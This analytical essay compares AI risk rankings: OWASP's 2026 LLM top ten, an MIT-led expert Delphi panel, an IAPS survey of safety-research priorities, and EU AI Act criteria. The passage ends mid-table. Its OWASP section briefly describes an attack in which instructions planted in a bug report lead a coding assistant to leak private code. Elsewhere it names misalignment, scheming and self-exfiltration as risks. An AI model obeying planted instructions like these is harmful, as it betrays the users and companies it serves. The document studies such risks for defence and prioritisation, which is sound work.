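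Another possible explanation is that the classifiers filed many injections under other risks. The blogger Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that sorts the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and final effects. One attack can involve all three. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in a public bug report, and a coding assistant with broad permissions might follow them and copy a company's private code. This attack combines prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure. If each incident gets a single label, and whoever recorded it knew what leaked but not how, the incident is not counted as prompt injection.

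OWASP could, with fairly little effort, reread a sample of the disclosure and agency incidents and count how many began with an injection. A high share would suggest that the labels, rather than good defences, explain much of the low count of injection incidents. To measure the effect of defences, researchers would need data on blocked attempts, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences.

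### Whether a quarter is the right weight

The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of incident data could wrongly outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners. They consider a one-quarter weight for the incident data enough to move a risk up or down when the two sources differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to reorder the whole list.

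There is a standard way to choose such a weight when two sources estimate the same quantity. If their errors are unrelated and neither source leans in one direction, the best weight for the incidents is

w = σv² / (σv² + σi²)

where σv² is the average squared error of the votes and σi² that of the incidents. A quarter is right if the second is three times the first. Nobody has measured either, so 25% is a guess, though not an unreasonable one for a first attempt.

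Under the formula, the project's two main worries about the data also have different consequences. If the problem is random noise, OWASP should raise the weight of incidents in later editions, because noise averages out as years of data accumulate. The defence effect is a bias, so ten years of records would understate a well-defended risk just as one year does. It might be better to give incidents a low weight for prompt injection and a higher one for misinformation, which companies seem to fight less hard. But the project could get almost any order it wanted by choosing a weight for each risk, unless it set the weights before looking at the results.

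Incident counts also call for caution because reporting is uneven. A reporter can easily spot a false answer from a public chatbot, but a company that leaks data through an internal assistant may tell nobody. Vulnerability databases list known flaws, whether or not an attacker has used them, while harm databases list events. Counting every record once also ignores severity, since a theft of a million medical files would count the same as a chatbot's invented refund policy.

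The 1,075 records discarded for lack of detail could also matter. The 6,639 usable records average 664 for each of the ten risks, so the discarded group is larger than the average category. If details are missing mostly because companies keep attacks confidential, the count will understate the risks that involve attackers.

New laws may change what gets reported. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. But the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If these reports reach public databases, product flaws could rise in a future ranking while excessive permissions stay underreported.

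The votes have weaknesses too. OWASP has put prompt injection first in all three editions, and many voters have presumably read the earlier ones, so their votes may partly reflect the previous rankings. Some contributors also work for companies that sell protection. Constantin points out that Wilson is chief AI officer at one such company, Exabeam, and advises reading his column on the list with both roles in mind. Security specialists may also rank misinformation low because they consider false answers someone else's responsibility rather than because they think them harmless.

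In the two big disagreements between the votes and the incident data, OWASP favoured the source that ranked the risk higher. It concluded that the incident record understates the risk of prompt injection and that the voters understated the risk of misinformation. This is partly justified, because defences can lower an incident count but can't raise it, so a high count is harder to dismiss than a low one. Easy reporting can still inflate a count, though, and misinformation is probably easier to notice than most of the other risks.

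According to the list document, the disagreements between the expert votes and the incident data "taught us more than the agreements did". Averaging the two rankings hides these disagreements. Publishing both rankings alongside the final one would let a hospital or a bank choose how much weight to give each.

### What moved the other risks

Not all changes since 2025 come from the new incident data, because OWASP also held a new vote and redefined several risks. Excessive agency is the clearest example. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, says in the press release that it is the risk on which experts' views and the incident data match most clearly. If the votes alone already put it at or near third, the incident data can hardly have changed its rank, and its rise must come mostly from the new vote.

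Voters had good reason to change their minds, because most LLM applications were chat windows or simple tools when OWASP drew up the early lists, and by 2026 many were agents with memory, file access and the ability to carry out several steps. The entry's rise doesn't seem to be due to a new definition. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, observes that little was added to the entry's text, and concludes that a danger people had long expected has now appeared in practice. The entry for prompt injection gained much more material on agents, but it was already ranked first.

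Misinformation is the entry whose rank the incident data most plausibly changed. If the vote put it tenth and the incidents put it second, an average weighted 3 to 1 toward the vote would be 8, two places better than the vote alone. But OWASP also widened the definition. The 2025 entry was mostly about users who trust fluent answers too much, and the new one includes false answers that trigger actions in other software. A wider definition covers more incidents, so the count would rise even if incidents had not become more frequent.

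Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry, and Invicti links this to a change of definition. The entry used to focus on attacks that stop a service, but the emphasis is now on attackers causing very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Agents make this worse because a single request can set off hundreds of operations.

A wider definition didn't always raise a risk's rank. Improper output handling now also covers text that can trigger commands in a programmer's terminal, yet it fell five places. Patel attributes the fall to the risks above it becoming more urgent, not to this one becoming safer. The ranks fit either explanation because they only show how risks compare with each other. Incident counts for each risk, published every year under a fixed definition, would help distinguish the two explanations if OWASP also tracked how many applications were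 in use.

To isolate the effect of the incident data, OWASP would have to compare the order from the 2026 votes alone with the final 2026 order. Both orders use the same voters and definitions, so any difference would come from the incidents or from later adjustments. Most coverage uses the 2025 order as the baseline, which is wrong for this purpose.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency belongs so high on the list. He argues that an AI system needs plenty of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it will leave organisations less secure. This is an objection to the usual remedy and doesn't show that the risk is small.

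For developers, the exact order of the risks may matter less than the overlap between their defences. Eric found that the recommended defences for six of the ten risks are largely the same few measures: giving the model minimal permissions, checking authorisation outside the model, and checking its output before other software uses it. A team that restricts what its agent can reach would reduce the damage from prompt injection, disclosure and excessive agency, whichever OWASP ranks first.

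## One panel of 272 experts and its several rankings

In the MIT-led study of June 2026, Saeri and colleagues published several rankings from one panel of 272 AI experts in 37 countries, whereas OWASP blended two rankings into one list. The panel used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, see how everyone else answered, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

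### One scale for ten kinds of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. A risk could reach a level through any of ten kinds of harm. Five are fairly concrete: deaths and injuries, lost money, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. The other five are toxic content, discrimination, and harm to rights, democracy or privacy. Three of the ten are enough to show how the levels line up:

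| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
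| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. An event that killed 50 people would therefore count as substantial whether or not it also cost $50 million and violated the rights of thousands.

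Mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points gets

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

Its probability of catastrophe is the last number alone, 5%. The same points also give the chance of substantial or worse harm, 50% here, and the risks could be ranked by that too.

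These experts gave the chance of each severity level, so their mean severity already includes likelihood. Multiplying it by a separate likelihood score would count likelihood twice.

### Four ways to order the same risks

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks to their current practices. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. In a separate question, experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

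The next table compares seven of the 24 risks. Each cell gives a risk's rank among the seven, followed by its value where the rank is exact. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, no matter who or what uses them, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks by people using AI. "Competitive dynamics" is a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, and "misalignment" is AI acting against human goals.

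| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 1= (3.49) | 1 (21.5%) | 1= (12%) | 3 (21.6%) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 1= (3.49) | 2 (21.0%) | 1= (12%) | 1 (26.8%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 1= (3.49) | 4= (16.6%) | 6= (7%) | 4 to 7 |
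| Power centralization | 80 | 4 (3.47) | 3 (18.0%) | 4 (11%) | 2 (23.5%) |
| False information | 71 | 5 (3.44) | 7 (12.8%) | 6= (7%) | 4 to 7 |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 6 to 7 | 4= (17%) | 1= (12%) | 4 to 7 |
| Misalignment | 125 | 6 to 7 | 4= (17%) | 5 (9%) | 4 to 7 |

(The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land. They fit the team's own statements, but the site wrongly names fraud as the panel's top concern, so they call for some caution.)

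Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but falls to 7% with mitigations, below at least six other risks. Environmental harm isn't among the top five for mean severity, but with mitigations it ties with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%. Inequality and unemployment, also outside the top five for severity, remains at 11%. Overreliance on AI has the largest reported gap, ranking 8th of the 24 risks by concern and 20th by severity.

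Readers therefore see different rankings in different places. The paper's abstract lists the top five risks by mean severity. The project's website sorts risks by points for catastrophe unless visitors choose another measure, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*. The paper's executive summary names four "highest-severity" risks and leaves out competitive dynamics, which ties for first.

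### Means and tails

The probability of catastrophe depends only on the points for level 5, while the mean depends on all five levels. If M is a risk's mean severity and c its probability of catastrophe, the average level of harm when no catastrophe happens is

(M − 5c) / (1 − c)

For false information, this is (3.44 − 0.64) / 0.872, or 3.21. The last column of the next table gives this value for all five leaders.

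| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean level without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 3.09 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 3.13 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 3.19 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 3.21 |

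The last column reverses the order by probability of catastrophe. A reversal is nearly inevitable when the mean severities are so close, because a risk that gets less of its mean from catastrophic outcomes must get more from less severe ones. False information ranks fifth on mean severity because experts expect fairly serious harm from it even if nothing catastrophic happens.

The mean also gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor, the usual problem with averaging an ordinal scale. In money, the steps are far from equal. If a severe outcome costs $1 billion and a catastrophic one $1 trillion, the midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, the 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information adds $128 billion to the expected loss, while all the lower levels together add less than $1 billion. Ranking by expected loss would therefore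 give almost the same order as ranking by the probability of catastrophe. An agency that plans for disasters should probably use that order. Mean severity is more useful to an agency that deals with harms of every size and doesn't want a small chance of catastrophe to determine the ranking.

The two rankings are easy to confuse. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presents the top five risks by mean severity as the five likeliest catastrophes. Its list includes false information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, but leaves out environmental harm and misalignment, both at about 17%, and governance failure, at 14%. Axios also gives a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could kill millions of people, but the panel's severity scale also counts a loss of $100 billion with no deaths as a catastrophe.

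The website has a smaller error, describing these figures as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", when experts assigned points to the levels instead of choosing one. An average of 20% could mean that every expert gave catastrophe 20 points, or that a fifth of them gave it 100 and the rest gave it none. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give catastrophe.

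### Exchange rates inside the scale

The scale's exchange rate between deaths and money changes from one level to the next. Severe harm begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Catastrophic harm begins at about 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Relative to deaths, money therefore counts ten times as much at the catastrophic threshold as at the severe one. The researchers adapted the scale from two existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, so the panel didn't choose these rates.

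Those six led the team to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The severe level still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss falls between the two levels. An expert who gives such a loss a 10% probability could assign that 10% to either severe or catastrophic. The choice changes the expert's probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points and their mean severity by 0.1, which is twice the gap between first and fifth place.

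The exchange rates for harm to institutions are even harder to defend. The scale puts widespread misinformation campaigns on the same level as a loss of under $1 million. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Anyone who agrees would consider some catastrophes from power centralization a hundred times worse than one that barely qualifies, but the scale stops at level 5. These rates work like weights in a weighted sum, but nobody can vary them afterwards because each expert gave one set of points for all ten kinds of harm together.

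Experts also used the scale differently. One judged large-scale disinformation by its effect on democratic norms, the column that seemed most relevant. Another gave almost nothing to the two lowest levels for the same risk because disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine had already led to deaths. The rules allow both readings, but the two experts were answering somewhat different questions.

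The experts also disagreed about the baseline. One, quoted by PPC Land, counted losses without subtracting gains, calculating that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's income of $50,000, the damage would exceed $1 million even if AI benefited everyone else. Another asked whether harm meant the total or only the difference from a world without AI. Counting total losses makes almost any widespread economic change at least "substantial".

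Some harms have no column of their own. Experts rated risks to the welfare of AI systems using an adapted version of the human rights column, but many found the adaptation difficult, so the team left those results out of the main charts. Overreliance has a similar but less obvious problem, because its definition includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, neither of which fits well into any of the ten kinds of harm.

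### Different people for different lists

Experts rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise. Between 34 and 163 experts qualified for each risk, with the fewest for environmental harm. However, every expert could choose any risk as a top concern.

The severity ranking therefore compares risks rated by partly different groups of experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about risks in their own field. Environmental harm will rank too high if the 34 environmental specialists tend to give high probabilities to every risk, or too low if they tend to give low ones. A fairer comparison of any two risks would use only the experts who rated both. The team has published its data, so other researchers could make that comparison.

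This difference in who answered may explain part of the gap for overreliance. Its 111 specialists ranked it near the bottom for severity, while the whole panel ranked it eighth for concern. The team suggests that some risks outside experts' own fields may come to mind more easily, or that experts worry about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture. The second explanation seems especially plausible for emotional dependence. Counting how many of the 111 specialists also chose overreliance as a top concern could separate the two explanations. If many did, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason.

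The concern question has its own distortions. Experts could choose only three risks, so a risk that everyone ranked fourth would get 0%. Similar risks also split the vote. An expert worried about AI-designed bioweapons could choose either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks", but might not want to use two of three choices on one worry. Merging these categories would have given a combined share between 26.8% (if everyone who chose the first also chose the second) and 48.4% (if nobody chose both).

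The concerns are also widely spread. If respondents had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%. The top risk got only about twice that, and almost three quarters of respondents left it out. The order near the top depends on very few people. The five highest published shares (26.8%, 23.5%, 22.1% and two of 21.6%) can all come from whole numbers of votes out of the same total only if 213 people answered, which is close to the 214 who finished every round. On that reading, weapons got 57 votes, power centralization 50, disinformation 47, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality 46 each, so one vote separates third place from fourth.

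### Which gaps are larger than the uncertainty

The 95% intervals for the probability of catastrophe from each of the five leading risks all overlap, since each includes 17.5%. The true values can still differ, so it helps to estimate the uncertainty of each gap. If the errors are independent, the interval for the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information runs from about 2 to 15 percentage points, and the interval for the gap between weapons and false information runs from just above 0 to about 16. The intervals for the other eight pairs include zero. Even the two clearer gaps need some caution, because the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates will often look far apart by chance.

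The order by mean severity is even less secure, because first and fifth place differ by only 0.05. Assuming 71 people rated false information, it would have tied with the leaders if four of them had rated it one level higher on average.

The 10% line is a similarly unreliable way to divide the risks. Saeri and colleagues highlight that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Four of the five leading risks have intervals entirely above 10%, but the interval for false information isn't, and the team warns that small changes in the scale could move individual risks across the line. With mitigations, the five risks above 10% are all at 11% or 12%, while misalignment is at 9%. Unless the estimates with mitigations are much more precise than those for business as usual, there is little reason to put misalignment in a different class.

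These intervals show only how much the average might vary with a different sample of experts, not whether the experts are right. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, though they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths rather than 1 million. If the panel exaggerated every risk by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. But specialists rating their own fields may well exaggerate by different amounts, which could change it.

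The 18 probabilities also don't add up to an overall risk. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers say that the categories overlap and the figures aren't independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. But if a single event could count under all 18 categories, the overall chance might be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5%.

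### What the fall with mitigations measures

When experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 levels. Statistical tests comparing each expert's two answers leave little doubt that the panel expected improvement on every risk. They don't show that one risk would improve more than another, which a ranking by tractability would require.

The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but the order depends on how the analyst measures the fall:

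| Risk | Before | After | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 | 45% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |

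Dangerous capabilities fall by many more points than false information, but the two fall by about the same proportion. A risk that starts higher has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the larger drops. The others are that experts consider those risks easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. The study can't tell these explanations apart. (The figures after mitigation are rounded, so the middle five proportions could easily change places.)

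Experts may also have imagined very different efforts. The team kept the scenario description short because a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning they didn't know, so one expert could have pictured voluntary guidelines and another an international treaty. Nobody knows how much effort experts assumed or whether it was similar for each risk, so we can't treat the falls as tractability scores.

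The result for competitive dynamics has a further problem. Part of the danger in a race is that companies and governments skip reasonable precautions to stay ahead, but the scenario assumes they take them, which removes some of the risk that the experts were rating. The fall from 16.6% to 7% may show how much safer the world would be if everyone took such precautions, without showing that anyone knows how to make that happen.

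Environmental harm and power centralization have the smallest proportional falls. Experts quoted in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* give reasons consistent with this. They say that large models will keep using energy and that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. But the 12% for environmental harm comes from at most 34 people. If two of them had each given an estimate 34 points lower, the average would have been about 10%, making the risk borderline instead of level with the leading risks.

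A better measure of tractability would need a specific policy for each risk, such as efficiency standards for data centres or security rules for powerful models, and a stated cost for each policy. Researchers could then ask the same experts how much each policy would reduce the harm and compare the reductions per dollar.

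## Ranking AI safety research by importance and tractability

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked specialists what an extra $10 million would achieve in each of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Comparing reductions in harm per dollar requires a stated sum like this.

The survey ranks research areas rather than hazards. Evaluations of what models can contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm came second, which means the respondents thought such tests were a good use of money. It does not mean they considered CBRN weapons the second-worst danger from AI.

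### Two questions and one score

Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then rated areas within them. They marked their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
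- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team then multiplied the averages:

promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The importance statement assumes that the research succeeds, so only the tractability statement accounts for its difficulty. Neither statement covers harm the research could cause. One respondent warned that work on the top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, could also advance abilities with dangerous uses.

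The team invited 515 researchers, starting with those whose publications it had used as examples of each area, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per person but only 5.2 per area. The team left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

The table shows the five top-ranked areas, plus six others whose rank by importance alone differs greatly from their published rank. An equals sign marks a tie.

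| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank by importance | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1= | 1 |
| CBRN evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 5= | 2 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3= | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 5= | 4 |
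| Evaluating cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 11= | 5 |
| Understanding how models reason | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 1= | 12 |
| Testing which values a model encodes | 3.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 15.94 | 46= | 21 |
| Making evaluations more robust | 3.80 (15) | 4.07 (15) | 15.45 | 44= | 25 |
| Supply chain security | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 | 7= | 41 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 3= | 44 |
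| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 | 30= | 58 |

Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), falls 41 places, more than any other area. Supply chain security falls 34. Testing which values a model encodes rises 25 places, the largest rise of any area.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for nine of the areas that fell. Experts consider these areas important but hard to advance, and six of them are in computer or hardware security. A low tractability score here means that $10 million wouldn't buy much progress in two years, so the ranking might be very different for a government with $500 million to spend.

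The team also made a mistake in its list of the 15 most promising areas. It says each area had to average at least 4 on both importance and tractability, but two of the 15, including the work on how models reason, average below 4 on tractability. Exactly 15 areas do meet both requirements, but the published list leaves out two of them. These are communication and transparency between AI agents, and alignment with the values of different groups.

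### What three or four raters can settle

Only three or four people rated the importance of 29 of the 76 ranked areas, including four of the top five. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, forecasting would have ranked third, and with a 3 it would have ranked sixth. Security for model weights ranks 31st, but it would have ranked 22nd if one of its four raters had scored its tractability one point higher. The same change would have moved access control from 44th to 34th. That is still far below its rank by importance, so the drop from that rank is more reliable than its exact position.

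Having more raters makes an area's score more precise, but not enough to settle its rank. Detecting hidden abilities had the most raters, 16, and they largely agreed. If the errors in its two average ratings are treated as unrelated, a rough 95% interval for its score runs from 17.0 to 20.2, which includes the published scores of the areas ranked third to sixteenth. The 12 people who rated AI designs with provable safety properties disagreed more than the raters of any other area. That area ranks 45th, but its interval runs from 8.2 to 18.0, which covers the scores from about 11th place to 71st.

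These intervals are also accurate only if every group of raters used the scale in the same way. Five areas on interactions between AI agents rank in the top 18, and at most seven people rated each one. Much the same people probably rated all five, so if they scored generously, they could have raised the ranking of the whole category.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong sign of opportunity, but it seems to be weaker evidence than that, because they recruited many of the respondents for having published in these areas. A researcher who thought a field neither important nor tractable would presumably have left it.

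Some areas are missing from the ranking because they lacked ratings, not because they ranked low. They include all the work on fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and systems other than language models. One of the missing areas is methods for limiting the concentration of power through AI, a hazard that the MIT-led panel put near the top.

### Why the factors are multiplied

The survey's formula descends from a scheme for choosing charitable causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it exact definitions in late 2014, which EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets out:

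importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Adding them would make no sense because they have different units, such as lives saved per percentage point and percentage points per dollar.

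Suppose that solving 1% of a problem saves 100 lives, that a 10% increase in spending solves 0.5% of it, and that current spending is $20 million. An extra $1 million is a 5% increase, so it solves 0.25% of the problem and saves 25 lives. If current spending were $200 million, the same $1 million would save 2.5 lives.

Neglectedness can outweigh importance. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. If deaths measure importance and the two diseases are equally tractable, an extra research dollar does about 12.5 times (100/8) as much good when spent on tuberculosis as on cancer.

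The calculation assumes diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that if two problems are similar in scale and one gets ten times the resources, progress on it is roughly ten times harder. That follows if each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. The estimate fails where early work makes later work easier. To cover such cases, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with a more general factor, "leverage".

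The IAPS survey has no question about neglectedness and doesn't need one. Tractability times neglectedness is the share of the problem solved per extra dollar, and the survey's question about a fixed $10 million already measures roughly that. A separate neglectedness score would count existing spending twice.

The survey's ratings have no units, so someone could strongly agree that a solution would "significantly" reduce risk while imagining a cut of 10% or of 90%. The averages for importance differ by a factor of at most 2.5 and those for tractability by at most 1.9, whereas the scales 80,000 Hours uses allow a factor of 100 million for the size of a problem and 10,000 for solvability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that real differences in tractability are smaller than the solvability scale allows. Its reasoning is that a problem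 ten times less tractable than usual would need ten doublings of resources, about a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling normally brings.

If importance varies more than tractability, the survey gives tractability too much influence. For example, if one point of importance stands for a factor of ten and one point of tractability for a factor of three, access control is ten times as important as testing which values a model encodes and about a fifth as tractable. Access control should then rank higher, but the published formula ranks it 23 places lower.

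Coefficient Giving has moved in the same direction with experience. It now gives much more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it finds hard to judge over the medium term because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Karnofsky had already warned in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014) that nobody can assess the factors entirely separately, because judging how much a victory would matter requires some idea of which victories are possible.

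Even with exact definitions, analysts can misjudge the scope of a problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a critique of back-of-the-envelope estimates made with the scheme, gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. An analyst redefines the problem to include 100,000 more people in a war zone whom the plan can't reach, which raises importance a thousandfold. If the analyst assumes that tractability can fall by a factor of 100 at most, the plan looks ten times better, although it still reaches only the same 100 people. Careless estimates can therefore favour broad problems as well as narrow ones.

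### Which way tractability should count

It is sensible to consider how hard a problem is to solve when choosing a career, but difficulty is an odd reason to rate the problem as a smaller threat. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that ageing contributes to almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and that few institutes work on its causes, but treats the apparent difficulty of the problem as a major reason against working on it now.

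Let H be the expected loss from a risk and t the share of it that a given programme would remove. Then

loss prevented = H × t

loss remaining = H × (1 − t)

Raising t increases the loss prevented and reduces the loss remaining by the same amount. In this invented example, each programme costs $10 million:

| Risk | Expected loss | Share removed | Loss prevented | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
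| Theft of a leading AI model | $12 billion | 1% | $0.12 billion | $11.88 billion |
| AI-enabled fraud | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Fraud ranks first by loss prevented, while theft ranks first by loss remaining. A weighted sum hides the same choice in whether tractability raises or lowers a risk's score. If theft scores 8 for harm and 2 for tractability, fraud scores 7 and 8, and the weights are 0.8 for harm and 0.2 for tractability, fraud leads by 7.2 to 6.8. If the analyst scores difficulty instead, as 10 minus tractability, theft leads by 8.0 to 6.0 with the same facts and weights.

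A funder needs to know how much loss the programmes would prevent, while an emergency planner or an insurer needs to know how much would remain if they went ahead. A regulator comparing today's risks needs only the expected loss. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's panel judged risks with and without extra mitigations, so its answers can be used for all three kinds of ranking, but the mitigations had no stated cost.

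Adding points for difficulty to a threat ranking can also count difficulty twice, because an expected loss that already accounts for existing defences is higher for risks those defences fail to stop. The extra points are justified when the harm score assumes that an attack succeeds, as in the London crime ranking, which placed a crime higher if it was harder to defeat.

The ranking from the IAPS data depends heavily on whether tractability raises or lowers a score. Multiplying importance by difficulty (6 minus tractability) would move access control from 44th place to first, with supply chain security second. The result still wouldn't be a list of threats, because the experts rated the value of solutions. But reading the published order as a list of dangers would put weak access controls in the bottom half, partly because they are hard to fix.

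Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents an agenda with separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. Irregular wrote the agenda with the research organisation RAND, with input from more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective priorities are shared tools, such as assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important priorities tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

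Tractability also depends on the means used to reduce a risk, so a single score for each risk can mislead even a funder. The IAPS survey covered only technical research, not policy. Four experts doubted that $10 million of research would do much for access control, but they didn't rate a law requiring AI companies to restrict access to their models' weights, which might achieve more.

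## Reversibility and breadth as criteria in European Union law

European Union (EU) law requires officials and companies to consider how many people an AI harm could reach and whether anyone could undo it, but it gives no weights for combining these criteria. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For systems, *Article 7* of the Act lists 11 factors that the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list, which brings extra legal duties. For models, a voluntary Code of Practice lists nine characteristics that help to identify a "systemic" risk.

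A European Union regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act but left Article 7 and the high-risk list (Annex III) unchanged. It postponed the rules for uses on that list, including Article 7, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still has the version of the Code published on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but under the 2026 regulation, following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

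### What the Commission must consider

The Commission can add a use only if it meets two conditions. The use must belong to an area already on the list, such as biometrics or the administration of justice. Its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must also be at least as great as the risk from uses already listed. The 11 criteria bear on the second condition:

| Point | Criterion | Kind of judgment |
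|---|---|---|
| a | The system's intended purpose | Reading the provider's documents |
| b | How widely people use it or are likely to | Measurement and forecast |
| c | The data it processes, especially sensitive personal data | Technical and legal fact |
| d | How far it acts alone, and whether a person can override it | Technical fact |
| e | Harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about harm | Record of incidents, and how far to trust reports |
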